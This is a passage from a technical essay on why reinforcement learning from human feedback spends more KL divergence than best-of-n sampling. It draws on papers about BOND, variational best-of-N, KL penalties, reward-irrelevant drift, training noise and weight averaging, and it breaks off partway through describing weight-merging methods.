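Tokens in real text depend on the tokens before them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones and the reward is a sum of local scores. They prove that the KL between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by the length of the response, goes to zero as the response gets longer. The total KL may still be above zero, because the result is per token. The result also requires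 n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples. Reward models that score a response as a whole don't fit the assumption of local scores. These theorems therefore make the good performance of best-of-n less surprising, but they don't guarantee it for a real model.

It can in fact be well below the frontier when there are few possible responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, a 2025 paper, has an example with three. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. We can work out best-of-2 by hand and compare it with the tilt that has the same expected reward, 0.145:

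| | Reward 0.016 | Reward 0.164 | Reward 0.820 | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.084 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.041 |

Best-of-2 uses twice as much KL as the tilt. It moves a lot of probability to the middle response because that response outranks the worst one, even though its reward is barely higher. The tilt accounts for the size of the rewards, so nearly all the probability it moves goes to the best response. In the paper's plot, best-of-n gets close to the frontier only at about n = 50.

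The proposed remedy, soft best-of-n, draws n responses as usual but then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ). For a fixed λ, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the tilt with β = λ as n grows. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL from the tilt to this distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With λ = 0.25 and n = 100, this bound is 0.13 nats. With enough samples, soft best-of-n can therefore get close to the ideal solution of reinforcement learning without changing any weights.

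### Best-of-n as reinforcement learning on ranks

Best-of-n is also the exact solution of a reinforcement learning problem, with a different reward. Let u(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. The KL formula for best-of-n came from the density of the winner's rank. When single responses are very improbable, as they usually are for a language model, multiplying the reference policy by that density gives almost exactly the probability that best-of-N returns y:

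$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, N\, u(y)^{N-1} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, N\, e^{(N-1)\log u(y)}$$

The best-of-n distribution has the form of an exponential tilt, where the reward is log u, the logarithm of the response's rank, and the penalty coefficient is β = 1/(N − 1). Drawing more samples therefore corresponds to weakening the penalty. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) derives this result, along with an exact version of the reward for responses that can repeat. The exact version adds a small correction, which made no significant difference in the paper's experiments.

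The logarithm penalises bad responses much more than it favours excellent ones. A response at the median has a log rank of −0.69, one in the top 1% has about −0.01, and one at the bottom 1% has −4.6. Moving from the bottom to the median therefore raises the log rank almost six times as much as moving from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n is less vulnerable to errors in the reward model because of this asymmetry and because the log rank does not depend on the scale of the scores. They do not test the conjecture separately.

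Best-of-n and the tilt on the ordinary reward are the same policy only if the reward is a linear function of the log rank. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove this and show that such a reward must have a highest possible value, and that the amount by which responses fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution with the right scale. For other rewards, the match is approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, the matching β is roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2 log n).

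The win rate is the probability that a response from the optimized policy scores at least as high as one from the reference policy, which equals the average of u. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that tilting on u itself gives the best win rate at each KL. Best-of-n tilts on log u, but for u close to 1 the logarithm is nearly u − 1, so the two rewards separate good responses by almost the same amounts. The win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1). By the paper's formulas, best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7%, compared with 67.6% for the best possible policy at the same KL. For best-of-4 the vs-optimal comparison is 80.0% to 80.4%, and for best-of-10 the difference is below a tenth of a percentage point.

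By this measure, best-of-n has the better target. If rewards are normally distributed, the tilt on the ordinary reward needs 1.78 nats to match the win rate of best-of-10, which uses 1.40, and 5.43 nats to match that of best-of-100, which uses 3.62. Reinforcement learning on raw scores can therefore appear to need up to 50% more KL divergence than best-of-n in this range only because the experimenters measured win rate, which it wasn't maximizing. This gap is small compared with the differences seen in practice, and it doesn't apply to the curves of Gao and colleagues, which show average reward. Training on ranks instead of raw scores also removes the disadvantage in win rate.

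### Training a model to copy best-of-n

Training on log ranks directly tests whether the target causes the gap. A perfect copy of best-of-n would have the same reward and KL. If a model trained towards this target falls below the best-of-n curve, the shortfall comes from the training or from what the model can represent.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues ran this test with PPO in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024). They minimized the KL of the trained policy from the best-of-N distribution, which amounts to reinforcement learning on log ranks with the penalty set by N. They estimated each response's rank by drawing responses to the same prompt from the reference policy in advance and counting how many scored lower than it. The estimates hardly changed after about 250 draws. N is only a number in the objective, so training towards best-of-500 takes no more computation than training towards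 best-of-5.

The reference policy was a GPT-2 model that continued film reviews from their opening words, and the reward was the probability that a sentiment classifier gave to "positive". Amini and colleagues compared variational best-of-N with three other ways of training:

- PPO on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.
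- BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, which trains on the best and the worst of n samples.

They ran each method at several strengths and marked the runs that no other trained model beat on both KL and reward, or on both KL and win rate. These runs form the frontier of the trained models.

| Method | Share of the frontier, win rate against KL | Share of the frontier, average reward against KL |
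|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

PPO did much worse on win rate than on average reward, which fits the theory because its objective was average reward. Using log ranks instead of raw scores as the reward helped on both measures. However, these results are shares of frontier points, which depend on how many settings were tried for each method and don't show how far apart the curves are.

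Best-of-n itself still did better than every trained model. Variational best-of-N, which has the same target as best-of-n, came closest but did not match it, so at least part of the gap remains when the target is identical. Fine-tuning the model directly on responses chosen by best-of-n did not close the gap either, as Amini and colleagues could not get a good balance of reward and KL that way.

A second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, used a separate and larger reward model for evaluation. With N = 100 for both, best-of-n again scored highest and variational best-of-N came closest. But variational best-of-N beat ordinary PPO only at low sampling temperatures, which make likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the trained policy's probabilities unchanged, the two had similar win rates. The comparison doesn't include KL, so we can't tell whether either method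 used less.

### Does moving in many small steps waste KL?

Gao and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning uses more KL because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Best-of-n sampling can also work this way. Taking the best response from each of N groups of N, and then the best of those winners, gives the best of all N² responses, so applying best-of-N twice is the same as applying best-of-N² once. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore give best-of-1,024. Each round produces a policy with a KL of 0.19 nats from the one before it, while the final policy is 5.93 nats from the reference policy. That is about three times the sum of the ten steps, but a single round of best-of-1,024 would produce the same policy.

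The exponential tilt behaves the same way. Suppose each round maximizes reward minus β times the KL from the previous policy, with no penalty for distance from the reference policy. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β). After k rounds, the policy is the tilt of the reference policy with coefficient β/k, which lies on the frontier. So if every step is exact, neither taking many steps nor omitting the penalty for distance from the reference policy wastes KL.

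Sessa and colleagues tested repeated steps by training T5 models to summarize news articles. They used the iterative version of BOND (best-of-N distillation), which trains the policy to copy best-of-n applied to an *anchor*, a recent copy of the policy. They set n to 2 or 4 and updated the anchor every 1,000 steps. The average log rank at a given KL was essentially the same as when they trained directly towards best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but the iterative runs kept improving after the direct runs levelled off.

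The missing penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on its own, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that adding a penalty didn't improve gold reward at a given KL. But real steps are never exact, and without a penalty, nothing in the objective reverses movement in directions that don't affect the reward, so such movement can build up.

### BOND against REINFORCE

In their main experiment, Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, as a conversational assistant. They compared REINFORCE on the ordinary reward with J-BOND, their practical version of iterative BOND with n = 2. They ran REINFORCE four times, with two sampled responses per prompt and a penalty coefficient of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Stronger penalties lowered both its KL and its reward. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than all four runs. Since the coefficients cover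 a thousandfold range, a badly chosen one is unlikely to fully explain REINFORCE's higher KL.

The J-BOND policy also scored higher on other tests. It solved 54.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 45.4% for REINFORCE. When Gemini judged each policy's answers against those from the Mixtral model, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, J-BOND averaged 0.07 and REINFORCE averaged 0.04. These figures come from each method's best checkpoint, not from checkpoints at equal KL.

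J-BOND differs from REINFORCE in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the target. It combines policy gradients with imitation of the better of two anchor responses, penalizes divergence from the moving anchor, and averages the anchor's weights over time, which by itself lowers the KL. Its reward is also a rough approximation of the log rank. A response gets −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both of two fresh anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. The average reward equals the log rank for a median response, but it penalizes the worst responses much less than the log rank would.

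Two further tests on Gemma 7B show that the way a model is trained affects its KL even when the target stays much the same. In one, the researchers kept J-BOND's target and varied the weight of imitation against policy gradients. An even mix gave more reward at a given KL than either part alone. In the other, J-BOND did better than the researchers' own implementation of variational best-of-N, which used only policy gradients, at five values of N from 4 to 512. All of these runs targeted best-of-n distributions or approximations to them, and exact solutions would have landed on nearly the same curve, but their KL at a given reward differed with the loss function.

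The rewards in the Gemma plots and the film-review experiment came from the same model or classifier that the policies were optimizing, so these experiments measure proxy reward or win rate, not gold reward. The Gemma comparison with REINFORCE also has no best-of-n curve, so it shows that better training can reduce the KL needed, but not how much of the gap with best-of-n it closes.

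## How much of the KL goes into changes that the reward does not ask for?

Probably a large part of the KL goes into changes that don't raise the reward, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments that compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n report only the total KL. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, pointing out that some changes to a policy increase its KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

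Suppose a response has ten places where either "don't" or "do not" would fit. The reference policy uses each half the time, and the reward model gives both the same score. A trained policy that always writes "do not" has a KL of 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, but gains no reward. That is more than the KL of best-of-1,000 sampling, which is 5.9 nats.

### Splitting the KL by score

To make this exact, group the responses to a prompt by their proxy score s. Drawing a response is then the same as drawing a score and then drawing one of the responses with that score. The chain rule for KL divergence adds up the changes in these two draws:

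$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\pi(s) \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_\pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The first term measures how far the distribution of scores has moved. The second, the *reward-irrelevant KL*, measures changes in how often each response appears among those with the same score.

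The second term is zero for best-of-n because it selects only by score, so a winner with score s is a random draw from the reference policy's responses with that score. It is also zero for the exponential tilt, which multiplies the probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor. A trained policy can therefore lie off the reward–KL frontier because its scores are distributed differently from the tilt's, or because it has reward-irrelevant KL. Only the first reason applies to best-of-n, and if rewards follow a bell curve, best-of-n needs at most about 21% more KL than the tilt for the same average reward.

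Suppose a trained policy has a measured KL of 20 nats, and its scores still follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, but their average has risen by two standard deviations. The shift in scores accounts for 2²/2 = 2 nats, so the other 18 nats come from changes that do not affect the scores. Best-of-30 raises the average score by 2.04 standard deviations with a KL of only 2.4 nats.

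Measuring the split for a real reward model is harder. Its scores have many decimal places, so nearly every response has a unique score. Each group then contains one response, and the second term is zero for every policy. The split becomes useful only if we treat scores within a narrow band as equal. Best-of-n barely changes the proportions within a band, whereas training can change them a lot. We also need enough samples from the reference policy to see how often it reaches the trained policy's scores. The reference policy exceeds a score four standard deviations above its average only about once in 30,000 draws.

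The measurement is much easier when the reward is either right or wrong. If training raises the success rate from 30% to 90%, the first term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or 0.79 nats. Any further KL is reward-irrelevant. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a solution, supervises every token. Among policies with the same success rate, the one with the least KL keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities within the correct responses and within the wrong ones. The distilled policy's excess KL equals its KL divergence from that minimum-KL policy.

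### Reward-irrelevant changes can still affect gold reward

Reward-irrelevant KL is irrelevant only to the proxy reward. Responses with equal proxy scores can differ in gold reward because the proxy is imperfect. Suppose again that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance. Among responses with the same proxy score, gold reward then still has 71% of its original standard deviation. One nat of reward-irrelevant KL could therefore raise or lower the average gold reward by as much as one original standard deviation. But the proxy does not distinguish between these responses, so optimizing it gives no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

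If two policies have the same distribution of proxy scores on every prompt, and neither has any reward-irrelevant KL, their average gold rewards must be equal. Gao and colleagues found that early on, PPO had less gold reward than best-of-n at the same average proxy reward, but it later reached a higher peak. Either the scores were distributed differently around the same average, or PPO's reward-irrelevant changes affected gold reward, first lowering it and later raising it. These differences in gold reward were modest compared with the difference in KL, so if most of PPO's KL was reward-irrelevant, most of those changes had little net effect on quality.

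### Exact gradients also cause reward-irrelevant changes

Training noise is one source of such changes, but they would occur even if every gradient were exact. Consider a single prompt and a policy with a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. The probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. A step of size η along the exact gradient of the expected reward changes each logit by

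$$\Delta_y = \eta \, \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the average reward. The change depends on the response's own probability, so a common correct response gains more than a rare one that is just as good. For two correct responses a and b, the logarithm of their probability ratio changes by η(π(a) − π(b))(1 − r̄), which favours whichever was already more likely.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a small environment with three correct tokens. The model was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. The total probability of the correct tokens stayed high, but the ratios between their probabilities kept growing until one token dominated. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning disproportionately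 boosts the correct responses that the original model already favoured.

Much of the KL can be reward-irrelevant if some responses are much more common than others. Suppose that one correct and one wrong answer each have a probability of 5%, while 450 other correct answers and 450 other wrong ones have 0.1% each. A gradient step moves the logits of the two common answers 50 times as far as those of the rare ones. For a small step, about 86% of the KL is reward-irrelevant, so the step uses about seven times the minimum KL for the same gain in reward.

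The *natural-gradient* step avoids this by giving the largest rise in reward for a given small KL, rather than for a given small change in the weights as an ordinary gradient step does. In this example, the natural-gradient step changes every logit by η(r(y) − r̄), regardless of how common the response is, which produces an exact exponential tilt.

A real language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, rather than a separate logit for each response, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. Suppose one weight controls the length of answers, and longer answers earn more reward on one prompt in ten and make no difference on the others. The ideal policy would write longer answers only where they help. If training can change only this weight, answers get longer on every prompt, and nine tenths of the KL comes from prompts where the extra length earns nothing. A large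 network can tell many prompts apart, but training can still spread a habit to prompts where it earns no reward.

### How the waste adds up in a small step

We can combine both effects in one formula for a small step. Let h(y) be the change in a response's log-probability, and let c be the correlation between h and the reward over the reference policy's responses, after subtracting each prompt's average reward. For a small step, the KL is half the variance of h, and the gain in reward is

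$$\Delta R \approx c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward within a prompt. The best possible policy has c = 1, so a step with a smaller correlation needs 1/c² times as much KL for the same gain. The correlation is a product of two quantities, ρ and cos φ:

$$\frac{\text{KL used}}{\text{least possible KL}} \approx \frac{1}{\rho^2 \cos^2\varphi}$$

Here ρ is the highest correlation with the reward that any small change to the weights could produce. It is unrelated to the probability ratio in PPO, which is often written with the same letter. ρ falls below 1 when the weights can't change the probability of every response independently. φ is the angle between the actual step and the natural-gradient step, and cos φ is the correlation between the changes in log-probability that the two steps cause.

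In the example with 902 answers, ρ is 1 and cos² φ is 0.14. In the example with answer length, ρ² is 0.1 and cos φ is 1, because there is only one weight to move. If ρ were 0.6 and cos φ were 0.5, training would use 11 times the least possible KL. By a rough estimate from WebGPT, PPO used about twenty times as much KL as best-of-n, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22 between the change in log-probability and the reward.

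These numbers only illustrate how moderate inefficiencies can multiply, because Gao and colleagues did not measure ρ or φ. The formula also holds only for small steps, but training moves the policy by many nats, and ρ and φ can both change along the way. Optimizers such as Adam, which Gao and colleagues used, rescale each weight's step separately, so they follow neither the ordinary gradient nor the natural gradient.

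### Does the quadratic growth of KL explain the gap?

Gao and colleagues attributed PPO's higher KL to the way its steps build on one another. They found that without a KL penalty, the KL grows approximately with the square of the number of steps. This growth can't by itself explain why PPO gains less reward per nat of KL, because efficient training would show the same growth.

Exact tilts, for example, stay on the frontier however many are applied. If scores follow a bell curve and each tilt raises the average by 0.1 standard deviations, then t tilts raise it by 0.1t standard deviations, with a KL of 0.005t² nats. Twenty tilts raise the average by 2 standard deviations with a KL of 2 nats, and forty raise it by 4 with a KL of 8 nats. The average reward therefore grows with the square root of the KL.

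Now suppose that each step also makes a reward-irrelevant change, always in the same direction and three times as large as the useful one. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, the total KL is ten times as high, or 0.05t². After twenty steps the policy has gained 2 standard deviations with a KL of 20 nats, as in the earlier example. The KL still grows quadratically and the reward still grows with its square root, but the slope has fallen from 1.41 to 0.45. The direction of the steps therefore explains the lower slope, and the quadratic growth occurs either way. (Random errors would partly cancel from step to step, so they would add KL more slowly.)

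The logarithm in the formula for best-of-n doesn't show that the method is efficient either, because reward also grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds 2.2 nats of KL and one standard deviation of reward. Comparing how KL grows with samples and with training steps doesn't show how much KL a given reward needs, because samples and steps are different units.

Reward in real training seems to follow a square-root law over much of the run. Gao and colleagues report that the proxy reward eventually rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, although the curves bend at low KL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a similar result from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found an approximately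 linear relation between reward and the square root of KL, with roughly parallel curves for different policy sizes. If both methods follow such a law, the KL each needs to reach a given reward is inversely proportional to the square of its slope, so a method with one quarter of the slope needs sixteen times as much KL.

More recent evidence also suggests that training keeps moving in much the same direction. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 training setups with verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper fitted a straight line over training time to each weight, and to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of responses from the original model. The line explained more than 70% of the variation for most weights and tokens. For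 example, the log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while that of "alternatively" fell.

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the responses that were successful at the start. Steady movement in this direction makes the KL grow quadratically, but it isn't necessarily efficient. The direction is an ordinary gradient rather than a natural gradient, so a constant share of the change it produces can be irrelevant to the reward.

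### Do KL penalties remove the waste?

A KL penalty discourages all KL, including the reward-irrelevant part, and the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has no reward-irrelevant KL. If policies trained without a penalty have a lot of it, adding a penalty should therefore increase the proxy reward reached at a given KL. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and proxy, and found that the penalty did increase the proxy reward at a given KL. Strong penalties also made the KL level off instead of rising throughout training.

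The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped for the different penalties, so a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. At the same KL, the penalized policies had higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. A penalized run needs more steps to reach a given KL, so its policy may learn to exploit more of the proxy's errors along the way.

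This result weakens the simplest version of the explanation, that removing the KL spent on reward-irrelevant changes raises the gold reward per nat. At least in this experiment, a KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but brought its gold reward no closer to that of best-of-n at the same KL. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they had seen some evidence of this.

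Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, tested KL penalties with a reward that leaves less room for such errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and rewarded answers that matched the correct one. With a stronger penalty, the model reached the same training reward at a lower KL, measured over whole responses. Many different solutions lead to the same final answer, so the model can change its solutions in many ways without changing its reward. The penalty probably prevented some of these changes, although Tang and Munos did not measure how much of the KL came from them.

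They also tested a faulty penalty that appears in some open-source code, which directly differentiates the usual KL estimate, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), with respect to the weights. The reference policy is fixed, so only the gradient of log π(y) remains, and its average over the policy's own samples is exactly zero. The penalty therefore adds noise but, on average, does not pull the policy toward the reference. The model trained this way was the least KL-efficient of all, whatever the penalty coefficient. Comparisons between papers that report using a KL penalty can therefore be misleading unless the code is correct.

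Which policy the penalty ties the model to also matters in practice. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) modified PPO to penalize divergence from both the reference policy and the current one. On a helpfulness task, this produced more reward than standard PPO at a given KL, and the advantage grew with KL. A separate language model preferred standard PPO's answers to the reference policy's 81% of the time, and those of the best two-penalty version 90% of the time, though the two were not compared at equal KL.

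The formula that He and colleagues give for the ideal update implies that the double penalty leaves the frontier unchanged. If the penalty coefficient is β and a share α of it applies to the reference policy, repeated exact updates end at the exponential tilt with coefficient αβ, which is also the ideal solution for standard PPO with that coefficient. He and colleagues say that the double penalty lets the policy explore regions that the reference policy rarely reaches, but because the ideal solution is the same, the improvement must come from how real training approaches it. This suggests that some of standard PPO's KL was avoidable.

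### How much KL can a second round of training remove?

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) tried to separate useful changes from unnecessary ones. They first made a teacher by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for many steps on a fixed batch of answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. They then trained the original model for ten steps to favour the tokens that the teacher had made more likely, with a PPO-style clip to limit the change. The scores below are average accuracies on three sets of competition problems.

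| Model | Average score | KL per token, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.9 | 0 |
| Teacher, checkpoint with lower KL | 70.6 | 0.022 |
| Student | 71.1 | 0.010 |
| Teacher, checkpoint with higher KL | 73.8 | 0.041 |

The student achieved 54% of the stronger teacher's gain with a quarter of its KL, but under a square-root law, a quarter of the KL would give half the gain without any improvement in efficiency. The comparison with the other teacher checkpoint is more informative, because the student scored slightly higher than that checkpoint with less than half its KL. More than half of the checkpoint's KL was therefore unnecessary for its score.

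Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the teacher's KL came from drift that didn't improve performance. However, they trained the teacher repeatedly on old samples, which probably causes more drift than PPO with fresh batches. Their KL is also an average per token, and a difference of half a point between the two models is small. The experiment shows training can produce a lot of avoidable KL, but we can't infer from it what share of PPO's KL was avoidable in 2022.

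### Does reinforcement learning favour solutions with low KL?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model in KL. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but the paper compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere, not with best-of-n. For mathematics, for example, the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a different language model. Copying them can require a large KL, because the original model might rarely have written anything similar.

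In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning at a much smaller KL. To find out why, the study compared four training methods on science questions. Two trained on the model's own current answers, one using both correct and wrong answers and the other only correct ones. The other two trained on outside answers, one with wrong examples and one without. Both methods that used the model's own answers had smaller KLs, whether or not they used wrong ones, so learning from wrong examples wasn't the main cause.

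This is consistent with best-of-n being even more efficient. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, the always-correct policy with the least KL comes from rejection sampling, or drawing from the original model until an answer is correct. If the original model succeeds 25% of the time, this policy has a KL of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Best-of-n approaches the same policy as n grows. Best-of-8 would be right 90% of the time with a KL of 0.95 nats, the minimum for that success rate. The usual formula gives 1.20 nats because it is only an upper bound when scores tie. With right-or-wrong rewards, reinforcement learning can therefore match best-of-n's KL at the same success rate but can't use less.

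Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients converge to the policy with the least KL among those that are always correct, but only under strong assumptions. Each update must fit the reweighted distribution of correct answers exactly, or with errors that shrink fast enough, and the set of policies that the model can represent must have a special mathematical form. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't have this form. An ordinary gradient step also doesn't fit the distribution exactly, and repeated steps can favour one correct answer over others, as the example with three correct tokens showed.

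Other work suggests that learning from the model's own answers isn't enough to keep changes small. *Denser ≠ Better* trained models on four tasks in sequence. With self-distillation, which used the model's own answers, accuracy on tool use fell from 49% in the original model to 10% by the end. GRPO changed the weights less, and the final model scored higher than the original in every category. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on answers generated only by the initial model did not prevent forgetting, but generating fresh answers every epoch reduced it substantially. In the distillation experiments of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), the learning rate predicted forgetting better than the source of the answers did.

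Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning reaches the least possible KL in practice. They trained a small network to label images of digits, counting any even digit as correct for an even number and any odd digit as correct for an odd one. This task is simple enough to calculate which always-correct distribution of labels is closest to the original network's. They measured closeness by the KL with the original network first, the reverse of Gao and colleagues' order. A network trained on labels from this distribution forgot less of an earlier task than one trained with reinforcement learning. KL predicted forgetting very well in this experiment, so reinforcement learning had probably moved its network further than necessary, even with only ten possible answers.

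## How much of the KL comes from noise in training?

Training noise probably accounts for a large part of the KL early in a run and a smaller part later, so it is unlikely to be the main reason PPO needs so much more KL than best-of-n. The evidence is indirect. Several techniques that should reduce noise give more reward at a given KL, but most of them change other things too.

A policy-gradient step estimates the gradient from a limited batch, so it moves the weights along the exact gradient plus a random error. Training noise is the part of this movement that would vanish with unlimited samples at every step. Best-of-n has no equivalent because its random draws all come from one fixed distribution, and nothing carries over from one answer to the next.

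### How random steps add up

Suppose each step moves the policy a distance a in a fixed direction and a distance b in a random one. After t steps, the fixed movements have added up to a distance of at. The random ones partly cancel, so their total distance is only about b√t. Because KL behaves like half a squared distance,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}a^2t^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2t$$

The KL from the steady part of the updates grows with the square of the number of steps, while the KL from noise grows in proportion to the number of steps. For example, suppose the steady part of each step raises the average reward by 0.005 standard deviations using as little KL as possible, and noise adds 0.00125 nats per step.

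| Steps | Reward gain in standard deviations | Steady KL | KL from noise | Noise as a share of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 400 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |

If noise caused all of the excess KL, this policy would need five times the least possible KL at step 25 but only 1.25 times at step 400. Noise should therefore matter most early in training. In real training, the steady part also includes systematic changes that neither increase reward nor cancel out over time.

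Larger batches reduce the noise. With plain gradient steps, b² is inversely proportional to the number of responses in a batch, so quadrupling the batch size cuts the noise KL to a quarter at the same reward. Dividing the learning rate by four has the same effect but takes four times as many steps. Larger batches would help less with Adam, because it rescales each step. When noise dominates the gradient, quadrupling the batch size with Adam might only halve the noise KL.

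The amount of noise depends on D, the number of independent ways the weights can change the response probabilities. If training takes natural-gradient steps with batches of B responses, the noise KL after t steps is about D/(Bt) times the steady KL, where Bt is the number of responses drawn so far. A run of 9,000 steps with 128 responses each draws 1.15 million responses. By the end, noise would make up 8% of the KL if D were 100,000 and 90% if D were 10 million. A model with billions of weights could have either value, so theory alone can't determine how much of the KL comes from noise.

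### What the growth of KL suggests

The way KL grows during a run suggests that steady movement contributes more of it than noise does, at least once training is well under way. If noise caused all of the excess in the twentyfold estimate from WebGPT, noise would make up about 95% of PPO's KL, and doubling the number of steps would multiply the KL by only 2.1. But Gao and colleagues found that KL grew quadratically in runs without a penalty, which means that doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

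This argument overlooks that training can amplify noise. If two responses are equally good and equally likely, a random error may make one slightly more likely. Exact gradient steps then raise that response's probability more than the other's, so the difference keeps growing. With unlimited samples the two would have stayed equally likely, so the whole difference counts as noise, even though it no longer looks like a random walk.

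KL that grows in proportion to the number of steps isn't proof of noise either. Sessa and colleagues saw this pattern with J-BOND, which repeatedly trains a policy towards best-of-2. Even without noise, each exact round of best-of-2 would double the effective n, which adds about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL once n is large.

A more telling sign of noise would be reward that rises in proportion to KL rather than to its square root, because reward and KL both grow in proportion to the number of steps when noise dominates. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) plotted proxy reward against KL for three training methods on summaries of Reddit posts, and found that a straight line fitted well. This is weak evidence, since a short stretch of a square-root curve also looks nearly straight.

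### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of two runs is a more direct test. If the runs share the same steady movement but have independent noise, averaging keeps the steady part and halves the noise KL. The same reasoning applies less cleanly to averaging the weights of one run over time, because successive versions of a policy share much of their noise.

Sessa and colleagues tested averaging on Gemma 7B by varying J-BOND's anchor, the earlier version of the policy that it builds on. In one run, the anchor was a copy of the policy refreshed every 50 steps, and in the other it was a moving average that moved 2% of the way toward the current weights at each step. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL from the reference policy was clearly lower with the averaged anchor. Sessa and colleagues credit averaging with reducing variance and making training more stable.

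But the two anchors also differed in age. A copy refreshed every 50 steps is about 25 steps old on average, while the weights in the moving average are about 49 steps old. An older anchor restrains the policy more, which could itself lower the KL. Comparing the moving average with a copy refreshed every 100 steps would better separate the effect of averaging from the effect of age. The experiment also averaged only the anchor and measured the KL of the unaveraged policy, so it tested the effect of removing noise from the anchor rather than from the policy.

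In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) averaged the policies themselves. They trained Gemma 7B as a conversational assistant using REINFORCE, with batches of 128 and usually for 9,000 steps. Each run penalised KL divergence from a moving average of its own weights. They changed the order of the prompts between runs so that the policies would differ.

The weight changes from two such runs were almost at right angles. If each change is a shared part plus an independent part, the cosine of the angle between the two changes is the shared fraction of their squared length. An angle of 84 degrees, for example, would mean that only a tenth was shared. By this measure, most of the movement in the weights was specific to each run. The same may not be true of the KL, because many changes to the weights of a large network barely affect what it writes.

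What happened when Ramé and colleagues merged the runs is more informative. They tried two methods:

- Linear interpolation takes the plain average of the two weight changes. It lowered the KL and had less effect on the reward.
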